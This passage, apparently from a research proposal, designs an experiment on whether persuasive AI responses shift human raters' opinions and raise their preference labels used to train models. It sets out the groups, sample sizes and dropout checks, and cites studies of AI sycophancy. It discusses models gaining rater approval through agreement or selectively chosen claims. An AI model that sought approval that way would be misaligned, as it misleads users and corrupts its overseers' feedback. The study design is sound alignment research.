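| Eight-turn chat | 1.03 steps | 0.46 steps | 0.45 |

One reply shifted both answers more than a chat did, but these figures can't give a reliable ratio between the effects of the two formats. The researchers didn't randomly assign people to a format. Readers also judged a stranger's dispute, while the others discussed their own, on which they probably had firmer views. The experiments had no neutral reply, because participants often took neutral replies as approval. People may also like an AI that takes their side, whether or not it changes their minds.

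Ratings can also change without a similar change in influence. In the second experiment, the researchers told half the participants that a person had written the reply. Those participants rated the reply 0.64 steps higher than the others did, but it influenced their judgment about as much.

In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) had 200 Americans discuss three contested policies with one of four versions of the same model. People who got a version that put accuracy above agreement were 0.64 points less satisfied, on a five-point scale, than people who got the unmodified model. But with every version, participants changed their opinions in 36% to 39% of discussions. These figures include changes in any direction, and the researchers didn't tell any version to argue for a set position. Their instructions also changed the AI's tone as well as how much it agreed, so they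 can't tell which change displeased people.

Existing preference data can't settle the question either, so a direct test needs a new experiment. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, note that public datasets usually contain the prompt, the responses and the choice, but not the rater's state of mind or what she had read earlier. They suggest that stressful work could shift many raters' labels in the same direction and propose a way to check, but they have no data yet.

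### The procedure

The design below has nine groups. One sees nothing about the subject, and the other eight cover every combination of two formats, two versions of the text and two orders of questions.

| What people do | Versions | First question | Second question |
|---|---|---|---|
| See nothing about the subject | – | Opinion | – |
| Read one response | Persuasive or neutral | Opinion | Rating |
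| Read one response | Persuasive or neutral | Rating | Opinion |
| Have a conversation | Persuasive or neutral | Opinion | Rating of the last reply |
| Have a conversation | Persuasive or neutral | Rating of the last reply | Opinion |

The team would run it as follows:

1. A week ahead, ask participants their opinions on twenty subjects, including the one they will read about.
2. For each subject, collect twelve fact-checked claims on each side.
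3. Have a model write ten persuasive and ten neutral responses per subject from these claims, and give the same claims to the chatbot.
4. Tell everyone that the job is to evaluate an AI system, and give them ordinary rater guidelines.
5. Randomly assign each person to a group, and show the text or start the conversation.
6. Ask the two questions in that group's order, each on its own page.
7. Give a short quiz, ask what people think the study was about, and then explain what it was.

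Ruth might read a persuasive response about the insecticide, score it from 0 to 100 for how well it answers the question, and then say how far she supports a ban. The opinion question can't affect her score because it comes second, but scoring may affect her opinion. Asking both questions lets the researchers compare the two answers from one person.

### Why the groups look like this

Extra claims can raise both persuasion and ratings, so the persuasive and neutral versions each have twelve. All twelve support one side in the persuasive version, while the neutral version has six for each side. Rewriting the one-sided claims in a dry tone would not make them neutral, because the facts themselves persuade. The two versions should also match in tone, as in the study by Cheng and colleagues, who had GPT-4o write the disapproving replies in the style of the supportive ones.

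The conversation has to cover the same claims as the page. Alavi and colleagues used a second program that checked after every chatbot reply which facts were still missing and added them to the instructions for the next reply.

At the rate of the slowed-down AI in the 2026 expert experiments, twelve claims take about 350 words, or three replies of about 115 words each. Reading them takes nearly two minutes, and typing three messages takes perhaps another minute and a half. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) describes chats that had to last between 2.5 and 4 minutes, and the same limits would suit both formats here. But three turns are fewer than half of the seven in the British experiments, so equal results for the two formats would not show that a nine-minute conversation has no advantage. A team that can afford it should add a group that talks with an unrestricted AI.

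Half of the topics should be contested policies, such as the insecticide ban, because the persuasion experiments used them. The other half should be questions whose answers an expert can check but most raters can't, such as whether washing removes most of the insecticide from an apple. On these questions, the persuasive version should argue for the wrong answer half the time, which is possible even with true claims if the model picks them selectively. Researchers can then count the labels that favor a wrong answer, whereas on the policies they can only show that a label has changed.

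People in the main groups score a single response, because someone who reads both versions can't show how much either one changed her view. Real raters often choose between two responses, so a smaller side group should see both versions and choose one, which produces the kind of label developers use.

**When to ask for an opinion.** Asking people for their opinion just before they read the text would draw their attention to the subject and make them reluctant to contradict themselves. Asking a week earlier, among questions on nineteen other subjects, largely avoids both problems. Some people won't come back, but they leave before random assignment, so their absence can't make the groups differ.

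Asking readers for their opinion after they read a text can change how they rate it. A reader who has just said she supports a ban may feel that she ought to approve of a response that argues for one. Researchers often collect opinions and ratings together. *I understand your perspective* (2026) asked annotators on one page whether they agreed with each message and which message was more likely to change someone's view. *Too Good to Be Real?* (2026) also put two questions on one page and told annotators to treat them separately. Researchers can check whether annotators managed this by randomizing the order of the questions. If annotators kept the questions separate, the persuasive response's lead in ratings should be the same whichever question came first.

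### What to estimate

In the earlier insecticide example, people who saw nothing ended at 46 on average, readers of the persuasive response at 53, and people who had the persuasive conversation at 56. Suppose that both neutral groups also end at 46. Suppose too that raters give the persuasive response 71 and the neutral response 68, and give the last reply of the persuasive conversation 74 and that of the neutral conversation 70.

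The static-to-conversation ratio for opinions is still 0.70, with the group that saw nothing as the control for both formats. People can't rate a text they haven't seen, so the ratio for ratings has to use the neutral version in each format as the control, which gives (71 − 68) ÷ (74 − 70) = 0.75. Using the neutral version also accounts for the last reply being much shorter than the full response, since both versions of the last reply are equally short.

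The rating shift per point of opinion shift is the persuasive version's lead in ratings divided by its lead in opinions. For readers, this is 3 ÷ 7, or 0.43. This ratio doesn't prove that the changed opinions caused the better ratings. To test that, the team has to change opinions with one text and collect ratings of another, which takes two more groups. One group reads a persuasive message about the ban and the other reads a message about something else. Both then rate the same new response in favor of the ban. If the first group rates it higher, their changed opinions are the most likely reason.

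The averages can also hide opposite reactions from supporters and opponents of a ban, so the team should report ratings separately for each side, grouping people by their opinions from a week earlier.

### How many people

The target is a 3-point gap in ratings between the persuasive and neutral responses. A 7-point opinion shift would produce about that gap at 0.45 rating points per opinion point, the middle figure from Cheng and colleagues' experiments. The interval around their chat result implies that quality ratings had a standard deviation of about 1.4 steps, or 23.5 points on a 100-point scale. The usual sample-size formula then gives 16 × 23.5² ÷ 3², or about 980 people per group. Eleven groups need about 10,800 people, so the team has to recruit about 12,000 if a tenth drop out.

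With that sample, the ratio of 0.70 for opinions would have a 95% interval of about 0.6 to 0.8, assuming a standard deviation of 20 points and earlier opinions that account for half of the variance. That would rule out a ratio of 0.2.

The ratio for ratings would be almost useless, with an interval of about 0.1 to 1.4, because it divides one small gap by another. Narrowing the interval to 0.2 on either side of the estimate would take about 11,000 people in each group. It would take fewer people if each rater scored ten items on ten subjects, five persuasive and five neutral, and gave opinions only at the end. Each rater's strictness or generosity would then cancel out when the two sets of scores are compared. If these differences between raters account for half of the variance, about 1,100 raters per format would be as informative as 11,000 people per group scoring one item each.

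The test of question order is also weak, because with 980 people per group it would reliably detect only changes of about 4 points or more in the persuasive version's lead.

### How it can go wrong

More people may quit one format than the other, as in the conspiracy experiment. In one experiment in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026), which tested warnings about AI persuasion, 7.9% of the control group left after random assignment, compared with 10.3% and 11.6% of the two groups that got a warning. The researchers found only limited evidence that dropout really differed between groups (the largest gap had p = 0.064), and their results barely changed when they left out the group that lost the most people.

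A stricter check, called Lee bounds, is to trim the group that kept more people. Suppose 99% of readers finish but only 95% of people in conversations do. The team recalculates the gap between formats twice, once without the 4% of readers with the highest final opinions and once without the 4% with the lowest. With a standard deviation of 20, this moves the readers' average by about 1.8 points each way, which is more than half of the 3-point gap. So it is better to prevent uneven dropout, for instance by having everyone type a practice message before the random assignment, so that people who dislike typing leave before they are assigned.

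Readers may skim, which makes the written response look weaker than it is. In the preprint of their sycophancy study, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) describe showing the text one paragraph at a time, which also lets a team record how long people spend on each paragraph. A few seconds on a paragraph followed by a long wait for the "next" button is a clear sign of skimming. Quiz answers are another sign. If readers recognize far fewer claims than people who had the conversation, the formats did not deliver the same content. Alavi and colleagues also included two facts in their quiz that people hadn't seen, for which the right answer was "I have not seen this information before." The main estimate should keep everyone, since people in conversations can't skim in the same way and removing the skimmers would bias the comparison.

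Raters may also answer almost at random, and repeating some items would reveal this. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten raters judged 75 pairs of responses again after three days and preferred the same one 68% of the time. Raters who had a favorite in every pair and picked it 80% of the time would be expected to match their earlier choices at that rate (0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68). Agreement near 50% would mean the ratings carry almost no information.

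Participants who guess that the study is about persuasion have in effect warned themselves, and may resist. The warnings in the literacy study cut persuasion by about 46% (interval 33% to 58%). The final question will identify some of the participants who guessed, and their opinions will have moved less than other people's. Mixing in ordinary items, such as a recipe or a tax question, makes the purpose harder to guess.

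A low ratio reflects poor writing rather than the format if the persuasive response barely moves readers compared with people who saw nothing, or if the best of the ten responses are as persuasive as the conversation and the rest do little. A difference in opinion between readers of the neutral text and people who saw nothing is a sign that the neutral text has failed. A pilot study with a few hundred readers would catch most of these problems before the main experiment.

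### What each result would mean

| Result | What it means for someone who relies on single-response labels |
|---|---|
| The opinion ratio is well above 0.2, and people whose opinions had already changed rate the same new response higher | Raters are open to persuasion and their labels reward it. More labels won't help. The developer should have someone else check the claims, or compare raters' opinions before and after reading. |
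| The opinion ratio is well above 0.2 and the persuasive response gets better ratings, but people whose opinions had already changed rate the new response no higher | The labels reward something else in persuasive text, perhaps its confidence. Tracking raters' opinions won't fix this, but guidelines or checks aimed at that feature might. |
| The opinion ratio is well above 0.2, but ratings of the two versions are equivalent | Raters change their minds, but it doesn't show in their labels. The labels are usable, though the raters themselves have still been persuaded. |
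| The whole interval for the opinion ratio is below 0.2, and ratings of the two versions are equivalent | Reading one response is fairly safe. Labels from people who talk with the model need a separate check. |
| The persuasive response gets lower ratings from both supporters and opponents | Raters penalize one-sided text, so training on their labels would discourage it. |
| The persuasive response gets better ratings only when the opinion question comes first | The questionnaire creates the effect. Ordinary labels, which come without an opinion question, are probably less affected. |
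| Raters score persuasive responses that argue for a wrong answer as highly as those that argue for the right one | Labels on subjects that raters can't check are unreliable, whatever happens on policy questions. |
| The interval for the opinion ratio runs from below 0.2 to about 1 | The experiment was too small to say. It is no evidence that the labels are safe. |
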